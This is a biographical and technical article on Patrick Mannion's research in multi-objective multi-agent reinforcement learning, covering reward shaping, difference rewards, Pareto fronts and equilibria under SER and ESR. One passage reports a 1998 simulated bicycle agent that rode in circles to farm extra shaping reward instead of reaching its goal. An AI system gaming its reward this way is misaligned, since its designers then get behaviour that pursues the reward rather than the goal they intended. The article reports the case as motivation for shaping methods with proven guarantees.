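# Patrick Mannion: research on reinforcement learning with several agents and several objectives

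## Career, posts and the basic ideas of his field

Patrick Mannion is a computer scientist at the University of Galway in Ireland. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most research in the field involves one learner and one measure of success. Mannion mostly studies cases in which several learners share an environment, a learner has conflicting goals, or both. Throughout this work, he asks how such programs should learn when success has more than one measure.

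*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Irissappane, Mannion and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that real decisions generally involve trade-offs between objectives, which often conflict. Traffic control, water management and the running of power stations all involve such trade-offs. Nearly everything Mannion has published on these problems is joint work.

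### Career

Mannion took a bachelor's degree in civil engineering in 2012 and a higher diploma in software design and development in 2013, according to his staff page, University of Galway's *Dr Patrick Mannion*. Both are from the same university, then called the National University of Ireland Galway. Alongside papers on traffic signals and learning agents, his publication list includes a 2015 engineering article on why pyrite-bearing mudstone expands.

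He stayed on for a doctorate in machine learning and finished his thesis, *Knowledge-Based Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in August 2017. The staff page lists the degree under 2018, possibly the year it was conferred. A scholarship from the university's College of Engineering and Informatics funded the first 12 months, and one from the Irish Research Council's Government of Ireland scheme funded 28 months. University of Galway dates the two awards to October 2013 and October 2014, so the money would have lasted until about January 2017.

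That month he began teaching at Galway-Mayo Institute of Technology (now part of Atlantic Technological University), and he stayed until May 2019. His biography on the university's staff page calls him a permanent lecturer in this job, but the employment record on the same page lists him as "Assistant Lecturer in Computing". The second is more likely right, since Fulbright Ireland's *Patrick Mannion*, written while he held the post, gives the same job title. He also earned postgraduate certificates in teaching (2018) and in sensors for autonomous vehicles (2019).

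In July and August 2018, Mannion used a Fulbright award to work with Kagan Tumer at Oregon State University on designing reward functions that help several agents coordinate. Tumer's research had already been an important source for Mannion's thesis. In 2019 the two published a conference paper with Golden Rockefeller on training agents for tasks that need close teamwork by starting them on easier tasks.

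Mannion returned to Galway as a lecturer in June 2019. In September 2025 the university listed him as Lecturer Above the Bar / Assistant Professor in Computer Science; "above the bar" refers to the upper part of the Irish lecturer scale. There is no sign of a change in 2026. He also directs a postgraduate certificate in AI for professionals, a part-time online programme with an average intake of 20. University of Galway's *Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the listing for a short course that starts in January 2027, still names him as the certificate's director. The university's *Artificial Intelligence for Professionals (Pgcert)* describes the certificate as a course for people, many of them managers, who need to understand AI well enough to lead projects but do not need to program it.

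Mannion has also done a good deal of editing and organising outside the university. He became deputy editor of *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, an AI journal, in 2020, but it is unclear whether he still holds that post. Maximum Academic Press took over the journal from the 2026 volume, according to a notice on its old home page, Cambridge University Press' *Knowledge Engineering Review*. In a mailing that April, The Knowledge Engineering Review (2026) named Guilin Qi and Arijit Khan as leaders of the editorial board and did not mention a deputy. Mannion's university profile still listed him as deputy editor that month, but it also still listed Cambridge as the publisher, so it is weak evidence that he remains in the post.

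He co-chaired the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop in São Paulo (2017), Stockholm (2018) and Montreal (2019), and joined its senior steering committee in May 2019. He then helped to found a second series, the Multi-Objective Decision Making workshop (MODeM). He organised its first meeting, held online in July 2021, with Conor Hayes, also at Galway, and Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia; MODeM (2021) reported ten submissions. He co-organised the later editions in Kraków, Santiago de Compostela and Bologna (MODeM, *Multi-Objective Decision Making Workshop at ECAI 2025*, 2025). *MODeM 2026 at IJCAI-ECAI* (Rădulescu, 2026) lists him as a senior adviser for the Bremen meeting and four others as organisers. The organisers' 2021 list of topics did not include ethics. They had added ethical AI by 2025, and in 2026 they added the alignment of AI with human aims.

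### A generator that must be cheap and clean

Mannion's thesis works out in detail an example that introduces the basic ideas of his field. A power station has to meet demand hour by hour while keeping down both its fuel costs and its emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide. These two goals conflict, most strongly when the station is already close to the best it can do on one of them.

An agent is a learning program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. For example, an agent might control one generator. Each hour it receives a state, made up of the change in demand since the previous hour and the generator's previous output. The agent then takes an action by choosing one of 101 output levels from the generator's minimum to its maximum, though limits on how fast the machine can speed up or slow down rule out some of them. It receives a reward and a new state, and the cycle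 repeats for 24 hours. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

Suppose for the moment that only fuel matters. The reward is then a scalar reward, a single number: minus the cost of that hour's fuel. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, the algorithm Mannion used in the thesis, searches for that policy by keeping a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run worth of each action a in each state s. After every step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

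Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression in brackets is the error, the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the old one in the table. The new estimate is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent adds to the table. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally picks one at random, because otherwise it would never find out that an untried action is better.

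When emissions are included again, the agent receives a reward vector with one number for each objective, minus the cost and minus the emissions. This is the only difference between ordinary and multi-objective reinforcement learning, but it means that the "max" in the formula no longer has a clear meaning. One output level can be better on cost and worse on emissions than another, and the two vectors alone don't determine which is larger.

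In an invented example, the station can run its day in four ways, each with a cost and an emissions figure in arbitrary units, where lower is better.

| Schedule | Fuel cost | Emissions | Equally weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 |

B is both cheaper and cleaner than D, so nobody who cares only about these two quantities should choose D. B is said to dominate D. None of A, B and C dominates another, because switching between any two of them improves one objective and worsens the other, so dominance alone cannot settle the choice among them. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that cannot improve on one objective without loss on another.

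The most common way to make the choice is linear scalarisation, which turns the vector into one number by a weighted sum so that Q-learning can run as before. It is simple, and the weights let a user express how much each objective matters. Mannion used it in the generator study, with weights of 0.225 for cost, 0.275 for emissions and 0.5 for a third term that penalises breaches of the station's technical limits. He chose these weights by trying many values and looking for a good balance, so they reflect tuning more than anyone's view of how much emissions matter.

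Another limitation of linear scalarisation, which Mannion acknowledges in the thesis, citing earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues, is that it can reach only the convex parts of the Pareto front. It therefore misses schedule B. If w is the weight on cost and 1 − w the weight on emissions, the weighted totals are 10 − 8w for A, 7 for B and 2 + 8w for C. B beats A only if w is below 3/8, and beats C only if w is above 5/8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so an agent that learns from a weighted sum will never settle on B.

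That matters because a user could want B. If the regulator caps emissions at 8 a day and the operator wants the cheapest schedule under the cap, B is the best choice, because A breaks the cap and C costs 10 while B costs 7. The operator's preferences can be described by a utility function, which assigns a value to each combination of results on the objectives. A weighted sum is one such function, but a utility function can also contain a threshold, like the cap, or give less and less credit for each further improvement. In a survey with two Brussels colleagues, Rădulescu and Mannion (2019) treat users' preferences in this general way, as functions that map a vector of results to a single number.

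If the operator may alternate between A and C from day to day, the average is 6 on cost and 6 on emissions, which is better than B on both. This is acceptable only if the cap applies to the average rather than to each day, because A breaks the cap every time it runs. So a full description of what a user wants must include the utility function and say whether it applies to the average or to each day's result.

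When nobody can specify the utility function in advance, researchers usually try to find the whole front, or a good approximation to it, and let the user choose afterwards. Algorithms like Q-learning learn one policy at a time, so researchers run them many times and record the outcomes that no other outcome dominates. Other algorithms learn a set of policies in one run, but when Mannion finished his thesis, he knew of no study that had tried them with several agents.

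### Several learners at once

A real power station has more than one generator. The version in the thesis has ten. Nine of them each have their own agent, and the tenth supplies whatever power is still needed to meet demand and cover losses in the power lines.

This breaks an assumption that Q-learning relies on. The algorithm is proven to find the best policy for a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, provided that it stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. With nine learners, the cost and emissions that result from one agent's choice also depend on the other eight, which keep changing their policies. An output level that worked well last week may work badly now, even though the generator and the demand are the same.

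Mannion let each of the nine agents learn separately, because a single learner choosing all the outputs together would have too many joint actions to consider. Nine agents with 101 settings each have about 10¹⁸ joint actions before ramp limits apply, and each further agent multiplies that number by 101. Separate learners may well settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. But an equilibrium can be poor for the station as a whole, and no theorem guarantees that the agents will reach the best one.

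Every finite one-shot game with scalar rewards has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. In a 2024 tutorial, Dixit, Rădulescu and Mannion point out that an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed when players care about more than one objective.

The designer must also decide what to reward each agent for. If an agent's reward covers only its own generator's cost and emissions, it scores best by running that generator low, and the tenth generator has to cover the gap, perhaps beyond its limits. If all nine agents instead receive the same reward for the station's total cost and emissions, they share a goal, but each has trouble learning how its own choices affected the reward. An agent that has just wasted fuel gets a good reward if the other eight happened to do well, and an agent that made a sensible choice gets a bad one if the others did badly. Researchers call this the credit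 assignment problem. In his doctoral work, Mannion tried to solve it by changing the rewards, but agents that learn from altered rewards may end up pursuing something other than a cheap and clean supply of power.

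## Doctoral research: added rewards for agents with several goals

In his thesis, Mannion asked whether a designer can ease the credit assignment problem, in which a shared reward gives each agent little information about its own contribution, without changing what the agents end up pursuing. He used reward shaping, which adds a further reward to guide learning but can lead to the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with extra reward for staying balanced. The agent learned that riding in circles earned more reward than reaching the goal. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) use this case in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to explain why they studied only forms of shaping that come with a proof. With several objectives, a careless addition could also make a poor compromise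 between them look like a good one.

Enda Howley supervised the doctorate and Jim Duggan co-supervised it. Sam Devlin, then at the University of York, had written his thesis on shaping for several agents. He helped with the first of the two proofs below and advised on the design of the Deep Sea Treasure, shepherd and generator experiments. Karl Mason, a colleague at Galway, provided part of the code for the generator simulation. All four are co-authors of the 2017 paper.

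### Potential-based reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed potential-based reward shaping in 1999 to prevent failures like the bicycle. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high for states that look promising. On each move from s to s′ the agent receives an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Without discounting, the added rewards around a loop sum to zero, so the agent can no longer collect extra reward by riding in circles.

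Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. In 2011 Devlin and Kudenko proved that it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when there are several agents. Both results were for scalar rewards. Mannion and colleagues extended them to reward vectors by applying the same algebra to each objective c separately. If the agent starts in state s₀, its extra rewards on objective c add up to

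Σ γᵗ [γΦc(sₜ₊₁) − Φc(sₜ)] = −Φc(s₀)

Each later state's potential enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. Only the start state is left over, because the agent leaves it without having arrived. The value of any policy π on objective c therefore becomes

V′c(π) = Vc(π) − Φc(s₀)

The shift is the same for every policy, so it does not change the differences between policies or which policies are on the Pareto front.

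Schedules B and D from the power-station example can serve as two policies. B is better than D by 1 on both cost and emissions. Suppose the designer shapes only the cost objective, there is no discounting, and the start state has potential 4. From there, B passes through a state with potential 9 and D through one with potential 1, and both finish in a state with potential 0.

| Policy | Extra reward, first move | Extra reward, second move | Total extra | Value on cost before | Value on cost after |
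|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 − 4 = 5 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −4 | −7 | −11 |
| D | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −4 | −8 | −12 |

B is still ahead by 1 on cost, and emissions have not changed, so B still dominates D. But the first move now strongly favours B. Shaping is useful because it steers early exploration like this without changing the final ranking.

The zero potential at the end matters in a task with H steps, because shaping leaves a remainder of γᴴ times the potential of the final state, and different policies can finish in different states. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks this term to nothing. If D finished in a state with potential 3, its total extra reward would be −1 and its shaped value on cost −9, so it would beat B on cost and B would no longer dominate it. Giving every final state a potential of zero prevents this, as does adding a dummy last step into a state with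 zero potential. Mannion used the dummy step in his finite experiments with this method. Devlin and Grześ had each found the same condition for single-objective tasks.

The proof is a short mathematical step from the earlier ones, but it gives designers the assurance they need, within limits. It guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies but not their absolute values, which matter to a user with an emissions cap. Mannion acknowledges that the guarantee could fail if agents choose actions by a rule such as reaching a minimum score on one objective. With several agents, shaping can also change which equilibrium they reach, for better or worse, even though the set of equilibria stays the same.

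### Difference rewards

A potential function helps only if the designer has some idea of what a good solution looks like. Difference rewards, which Wolpert and colleagues introduced in 2000, don't need that. Agent i receives the system's score G minus the score the system would have had if a default replaced that agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(actual) − G(agent i replaced by default)

In an invented example, a station scores −100 when one agent picks a wasteful setting, −93 when it picks a thrifty one, and −95 with the default. Subtracting the default score gives the agent difference rewards of −5 and +2. If the other agents waste a further 20, the shared scores fall to −120 and −113, so the thrifty choice looks worse than the wasteful one did before. The default score also falls by 20, so the difference rewards don't change. The other agents' waste cancels out completely here only because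 the score is a sum of the agents' separate contributions.

Yliniemi and Tumer had found in experiments that difference rewards help when there are several objectives. Mannion proved that, when the other agents' actions are fixed, an action that is Pareto optimal for agent i under the system's score is also Pareto optimal under the difference reward. The difference reward subtracts a default score that doesn't depend on what agent i does, so the order of any two actions in the same state stays the same on every objective. Colby and Tumer had already proved the result for two players with one objective in a one-shot game.

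Mannion's version covers any number of agents and objectives, but it assumes that the agents cooperate, that each joint action leads to one definite next state, and that states and actions are discrete. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, also states the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and joint action.

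This guarantee is weaker than the one for potentials. It covers one agent's choice in one state, not the rewards summed over a whole run. In the generator task, for example, the default is the agent's own output an hour earlier, so each choice changes the next hour's default, which the proof does not account for. The proof also does not cover comparisons between two joint plans in which several agents act differently. Mannion's broader conclusion, that difference rewards do not change the Pareto-optimal solutions of such tasks, therefore depends partly on his experiments.

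### Deep Sea Treasure

The simplest experiment has a single agent, which steers a submarine across a grid towards one of ten treasures. Its two objectives are a valuable treasure and a short trip, which conflict because the more valuable treasures are further away. Vamplew and colleagues designed the task so that the whole Pareto front is known. The front has ten points, one for each treasure reached by the shortest route.

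Mannion and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with linear scalarisation, using 100 different weightings of time and treasure, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Some agents had no reward shaping, some had helpful shaping with high potentials near the valuable treasures, and some had misleading shaping that drew them towards the top right corner, away from all treasures. All three groups ended with the same two policies out of ten, one leading to the nearest treasure (1 move, value 1) and the other to the furthest (19 moves, value 124).

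No weighting could reach the other eight, because they all lie below the straight line between the two extremes. That line rises by 123 over 18 moves, or about 6.8 per move.

| Moves | Treasure value | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |

For any weights, one of the two extremes has a higher weighted sum than a point below the line between them. Shaping cannot change this because it preserves the ranking that the weights produce.

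The paper tracks progress by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. The reference point here is 25 moves and no treasure. The policy that reaches the furthest treasure covers an area of 6 × 124 = 744, and the one that reaches the nearest adds 18 × 1 = 18, for a total of 762. All ten of the best policies together cover 1155. An agent that finds only those two policies still gets 66% of the maximum, so an agent can score fairly well while missing most of the best policies.

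With the good hint, the hypervolume rose above 762 for a while because the agents found some of the middle treasures while exploring, but they later abandoned these treasures. A second version of the task used different treasure values, so that a weighted sum could reach every point. All three groups then learned all ten policies, fastest with the good hint and slowest with the bad one. This is what the theorem predicts for a single agent.

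### Crowded beaches and pastures

No comparable test with a known front existed for several agents, so Mannion built one. In his beach problem, tourists start at two of five beach sections, and each may stay or move to a neighbouring section. Under the capacity objective, a section with x visitors scores x·e^(−x/ψ), which is highest when x equals the section's capacity ψ. The other objective rewards an even mix of two types of tourist, although 70% are of one type. The number of tourists far exceeds the beach's total capacity, so in the best outcomes most of them crowd into one section and the rest of the beach stays pleasant.

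Mannion found the true front by scoring every possible distribution of tourists. He then ran each method 50 times for 10,000 episodes, with equal weights on the two objectives. The table gives the number of optimal outcomes found across all 50 runs and the average hypervolume per run.

| Reward | Optimal outcomes, 50 agents | Hypervolume, 50 agents | Optimal outcomes, 100 agents | Hypervolume, 100 agents |
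|---|---|---|---|---|
| True front | 12 | 1.980 | 19 | 3.347 |
| Difference rewards | 12 | 1.974 | 16 | 3.323 |
| Shared, with hint "go to the middle" | 10 | 1.826 | 0 | 2.852 |
| Shared, with hint "spread out" | 1 | 1.455 | 0 | 1.967 |
| Shared only | 0 | 1.427 | 0 | 2.158 |
| Own section only | 0 | 1.187 | 0 | 1.939 |

The counts slightly overstate how well the methods performed, because an outcome counts as found if it occurred in any episode of any run, even if the agents never settled on it. But the hypervolumes are averages over single runs, and the same method wins on them by a wide margin. With 100 agents, difference rewards reached 99% of the maximum and the plain shared reward reached 64%.

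To use difference rewards, however, the designer must know the exact formula for the system's score and what every agent is doing, and must send each agent its own reward. Mannion tried a simpler substitute on an earlier beach problem with one objective. Each agent received only the shared score, estimated its own default score from that, and used the estimate as a potential. With 100 agents and one move per episode, this gave only a small part of the benefit, raising the average score from 7.29 to 7.75 out of a possible 10.30, while true difference rewards reached 10.19.

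Mannion showed that the same hint can help or hurt agents depending on how it is encoded. He used a task with one objective, in which 100 shepherds choose among nine pastures in a three-by-three grid. Each pasture has room for four herds and is scored like a beach section. The best outcome puts 68 herds in one pasture and four in each of the others, for a total of 11.77. Mannion gave all the agents a hint to go to the middle pasture. When he attached the potential to the pasture, so that an agent received it only on arrival, the average score was 10.50. When he attached it to the action of moving there, the score was 0.47. Agents with the shared reward alone scored 7.23, and agents that moved at random scored 6.95.

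With an action-based potential, an agent picks the action with the highest sum of estimated value and potential. All 100 herds start one step from the middle, so all the agents can follow the potential there at once, which ruins the outcome. This crowding is not an equilibrium, because if all 100 herds were in the middle, a single agent could raise the score by about 0.78 by leaving. The theorem establishes which outcomes are equilibria, but it does not ensure that agents find one in 10,000 attempts.

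Action-based hints can help. In the same task, a hint that sent each shepherd to a suitable pasture scored 11.73, though a designer who could write it would already know the solution. Mannion's study of traffic lights used a more realistic hint, which was to favour the longest queue, with a single agent controlling a simulated junction. Over ten runs, average waiting times fell by 10.5%, 1.6% and 5.3% at junctions with two, three and four signal phases respectively.

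### Generator scheduling

The ten-generator power station was the most realistic test with several agents and several objectives. Mannion trained the agents for 20,000 simulated days and averaged the results over 50 runs. He compared them with results that Basu published in 2008 and Mason in 2015 for the same station and demand. Basu used an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, and Mason used particle swarm optimisation. Both methods improve a population of candidate schedules and involve no learning agents.

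| Method | Cost (million dollars) | Emissions (hundred thousand pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Own generator's reward only | 4.11 | 28.83 |
| Shared reward | 2.76 | 3.91 |
| Shared reward, with hint "run high" | 2.72 | 3.68 |
| Difference rewards | 2.66 | 3.33 |
| Particle swarm (Mason) | 2.55 | 2.95 |
| Evolutionary algorithm (Basu) | 2.52 | 3.10 |

Difference rewards performed best of the learning methods, cutting cost by 3.6% and emissions by 15% compared with the shared reward. Agents that considered only their own generators produced more than seven times the emissions of those that shared a reward.

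Both of the older methods still did better than difference rewards on both objectives. By the unrounded figures in Mannion's table, the evolutionary algorithm's cost was 5.3% lower and its emissions 6.8% lower, and the particle swarm's cost was 4.4% lower and its emissions 11.4% lower. In the text, Mannion gives the evolutionary algorithm's cost gap as 4.2%, which does not match the table.

Mannion argues for learning agents because they can adapt while the station is running. In a second experiment, one generator, chosen at random, failed halfway through training. Agents with difference rewards settled on a new stable schedule much sooner than the other learners. This supports difference rewards over other rewards, but he did not run the same test on the evolutionary algorithm or the particle swarm, so he has not shown that learning agents adapt better than those methods.

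In another generator experiment in the 2017 paper, Mannion and colleagues ran the station continuously and compared two hints. One encouraged all nine agents to run high, and the other encouraged four to run low and five to run high. Costs were 1.6% lower with the first hint, and emissions were 1.9% lower with the second. A hint can therefore change the compromise the agents reach even though it cannot change the Pareto front. Mannion and colleagues suggest that designers might use this effect to build in a user's preferences. It could also favour one objective without the designer intending it.

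### Limits and later work

Mannion lists four main limits in the thesis: states and actions were discrete, nearly all the environments were deterministic, the groups of agents were fully cooperative, and the multi-objective experiments measured only two objectives. The agents also stored their estimates in tables, which become unmanageable in large problems. He expected shaping to help agents that use neural networks instead, but left open whether the guarantees would still hold. He also wanted more test problems, since the beach problem is one-dimensional and its convex front does not expose the main weakness of linear scalarisation.

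Other researchers have since worked on several of these points. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) cites the shaping research as early work on credit assignment with several objectives. It also lists newer developments: longer and more varied test problems in MOMAland and MOSMAC; the MOMA-AC method for continuous states and actions; and work on agents with different utility functions.

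Xia and Herrmann's method keeps the central idea of difference rewards but learns the comparison. During training, a neural network takes all the agents' observations and actions as input and estimates the value of their joint action on each objective separately. The method compares this estimate with a baseline in which one agent's action varies and the others stay fixed. The designer therefore no longer needs an exact formula for the system's score, and after training each agent acts on local information alone. In tests in a simulated particle environment, the method produced better Pareto fronts than those it was compared with. The agents share a single team reward, and the method combines its objectives by a weighted sum, so it does not extend to agents with competing interests.

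## Unknown preferences: work with Brussels colleagues and doctoral students

In the generator study, Mannion fixed the weights on cost and emissions before training began. That works if the designer knows what the user wants and can write it as a weighted sum. From 2019 he increasingly worked on cases where at least one of these conditions fails. His main collaborators were Roxana Rădulescu and Ann Nowé of the Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Diederik Roijers, who was then in Amsterdam and later joined the Brussels lab.

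### Starting from the user

The group follows the utility-based approach, which Roijers and colleagues set out in a 2013 survey. The designer starts from what is known about the user's utility function and uses it to decide what the algorithm has to compute. Many earlier researchers assumed that the algorithm should always compute the Pareto front. Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, objects that doing so can waste time on solutions of little use to the user.

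Of the four power-station schedules, the algorithm only has to find A and C if the user's utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights, because no weights make B the best choice. If the user might have a cap on daily emissions, it must find B too. The target in each case is a coverage set, a set of policies that includes a best one for every utility function the user might have.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2020), describes two situations in which it makes sense to compute such a set and choose later. A firm may not yet know the market prices that will determine how much each objective is worth. A patient may be unable to give a formula for trading the chance of a cure against side effects, but can still choose from a list of treatments.

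The practical guide, published in a journal in 2022, makes the case to engineers. It has 18 authors, including all four of these researchers, with Hayes and Rădulescu as joint lead authors. It argues that an engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir is making a decision that belongs to the government. It also points out that a single number does little to explain an agent's choice. If a robot with a scalar reward breaks a vase, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With a reward vector, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but added 0.5% to the risk of bumping into the dog. The owner can then judge whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave it too much weight.

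Their most concrete evidence comes from two studies of a wet clutch, whose piston has to engage quickly and smoothly. Researchers first trained a controller with one combined reward and got acceptable results. In a later study, researchers tried several utility functions and found some policies better than the original ones. This is only one control problem, but it shows that a designer who stops at an acceptable policy can miss a better one.

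### Whose rewards and whose preferences

With several agents, the designer also has to know whose utility counts. The survey classifies problems by whether all agents receive the same reward vector and by how their users' preferences are taken into account.

| Rewards | Preferences | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | One for the whole team | Agents working for one company | A coverage set |
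| Shared | Each agent's own | Players on a joint quest in an online game, who value money and equipment differently | A stable joint policy, or a negotiated deal |
| Shared | Each agent's own, weighed up by a social welfare function | Traffic control that considers pollution and fair waiting times | Rules that make it pay to report preferences honestly |
| Individual | Each agent's own | Commuters choosing between taxi and train | A stable joint policy or stable coalitions |
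| Individual | Each agent's own, weighed up by a social welfare function | An auction | Rules that make it pay to report preferences honestly |

The table has no row for individual rewards with a team preference. Rădulescu and colleagues consider that case unrealistic, because agents with the same preferences but different rewards still get different utilities.

Shared rewards therefore don't guarantee cooperation, but they make bargaining easier because all the agents can agree to discard a joint policy that another one dominates. When rewards are individual, a joint policy can be the best available for one agent and dominated for another. Most research, including the multi-agent experiments in Mannion's thesis, falls in the first row, the simplest case.

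### When to apply the utility function

The designer must also decide whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the designer averages the results over many runs, then applies the utility function to the average. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the designer applies the utility function to the results of each run, then averages the utilities.

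Suppose a user's utility is the product of two objectives, so a result with a zero on either is worthless. Option A gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance, and option B always gives (4, 4).

| Option | Average result | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5) | 5 × 5 = 25 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 |

A scores higher under SER, and B scores higher under ESR. With a weighted sum, however, the order of the two steps does not matter. At equal weights, for example, A scores 5 and B scores 4 under both criteria. Researchers who used only weighted sums could therefore ignore the order.

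ESR suits a decision made once, such as a choice of medical treatment, because the patient lives with one outcome, not the average. SER suits a decision repeated often, provided that good and bad results can offset each other. They can't when a power station has a cap on each day's emissions, so that case calls for ESR even though the station runs every day.

Some problems need both. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three employees who work with toxic substances. A large dose does harm within a day, while smaller doses build up over a month or over years. In the numerical version, the most skilled employee takes in an average of 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, and the other two would take in 28 and 56. The daily penalty rises most steeply around 25 units. On the daily penalty alone, the most skilled employee should therefore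 always do that task. But over 30 days this adds up to 525 units, well past the 400 where the monthly penalty rises most steeply. Mertens and colleagues, who include Roijers and Nowé but not Mannion, conclude that the field needs methods that handle several timescales at once.

### Games without an equilibrium

The choice of criterion has a larger effect when agents have different utility functions. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) proved in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* that a game with reward vectors may have no Nash equilibrium under SER. In their example, two players each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same vector.

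| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1: middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Player 1: right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Player 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two numbers, which is highest when they are furthest apart. Player 2's utility is their product, which is highest when they are equal. The two numbers always add up to 4, so whatever helps one player hurts the other.

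Whatever player 1 does, player 2 can find a strategy that brings the average result to (2, 2), and would switch to it from any other average. Any equilibrium must therefore have that average. But from (2, 2), player 1 can always gain by playing only left or only right, so there is no equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always plays middle and player 1 mixes left and right equally. The average is (2, 2), which is worth 8 to player 1. If player 1 plays left every time instead, the result is (3, 1), which is worth 10. Player 2 then has a reason to switch to right, which restores (2, 2), and player 1 can again gain by switching.

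In rock-paper-scissors, players escape this kind of chase by choosing at random. That doesn't work for player 1 here, because SER averages the results first, and lopsided results in opposite directions average out to an even one.

Under ESR, however, each vector in the table can be replaced by its utility to each player. This leaves an ordinary game with scalar rewards, so the usual guarantee of an equilibrium applies again. In one equilibrium, player 2 always plays middle and player 1 plays left or right with equal chance. Player 1 gets 10 every time, because (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally lopsided, and player 2 gets 3.

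A go-between who recommends actions can also restore stability under SER, as long as each player keeps the same recommendation over many plays. In the paper's example, the go-between tells player 2 to play middle, and tells player 1 to play left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. Neither player gains by switching to another single action. However, the paper's definition tests only such switches, and player 2 could raise their expected utility from 3.75 to 4 by mixing middle and right. If the go-between instead recommends left and right with equal probability, player 2 already gets the maximum of 4, so the conclusion still holds. If the recommendations change from play to play, player 1's results average out again and stability is lost.

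These results make SER harder to use with competing agents, but it can still be used. In *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, which Mannion did not co-write, Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2021) proved that an equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A utility function is quasiconcave if a blend of two results is never worth less than the worse of the two. In the game above, player 2's utility function meets both conditions, but player 1's isn't quasiconcave, because (3, 1) and (1, 3) are each worth 10 and their average is worth only 8.

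### Conor Hayes and decisions made once

According to his profile, Mannion has supervised or co-supervised two doctoral students to completion, both in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and is supervising four in Galway and one in Brussels. The University of Galway does not name the students alongside these numbers. The profile refers to the 2024 MODeM workshop as already held, and his University of Galway staff page gave the same count that December, so the figures describe late 2024.

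Conor Hayes completed his thesis in Galway in October 2022, supervised by Mannion, Enda Howley and Roijers. It is about ESR, which most researchers on single-agent problems had neglected. The 2020 games paper had shown that SER and ESR can lead to different behaviour with several agents. Hayes used a choice between two lotteries, with a utility equal to the sum of squares, to show that this also happens with one decision-maker.

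| Lottery | Possible results | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) or (2, 3), equally likely | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | (1, 3) with probability 0.9, (10, 2) with probability 0.1 | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The user should choose lottery 1 under SER and lottery 2 under ESR. This proves that the choice can reverse, but Hayes constructed the example for that purpose, so it doesn't show that this happens often in practice.

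Standard algorithms need changes to work with ESR. Q-learning adds the reward just received to the value of what comes next, but a non-linear utility can't be added up this way. Suppose the user's utility is again the product of the objectives, and an agent has collected (4, 0) and can now gain either (0, 4) or (5, 0). Each of these is worth 0 on its own. But the whole run is worth 16 with the first and 0 with the second, so the agent has to keep track of what it has already collected.

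When the utility function is known, Hayes's algorithms use Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible continuations. They add the rewards already collected to those in the simulated future and apply the utility function to the total. One version also keeps a probability distribution over how good each choice is and samples from it to decide what to try next. Mathieu Reymond in Brussels supplied part of the code for one of the test problems, a version of generator scheduling with renewable energy.

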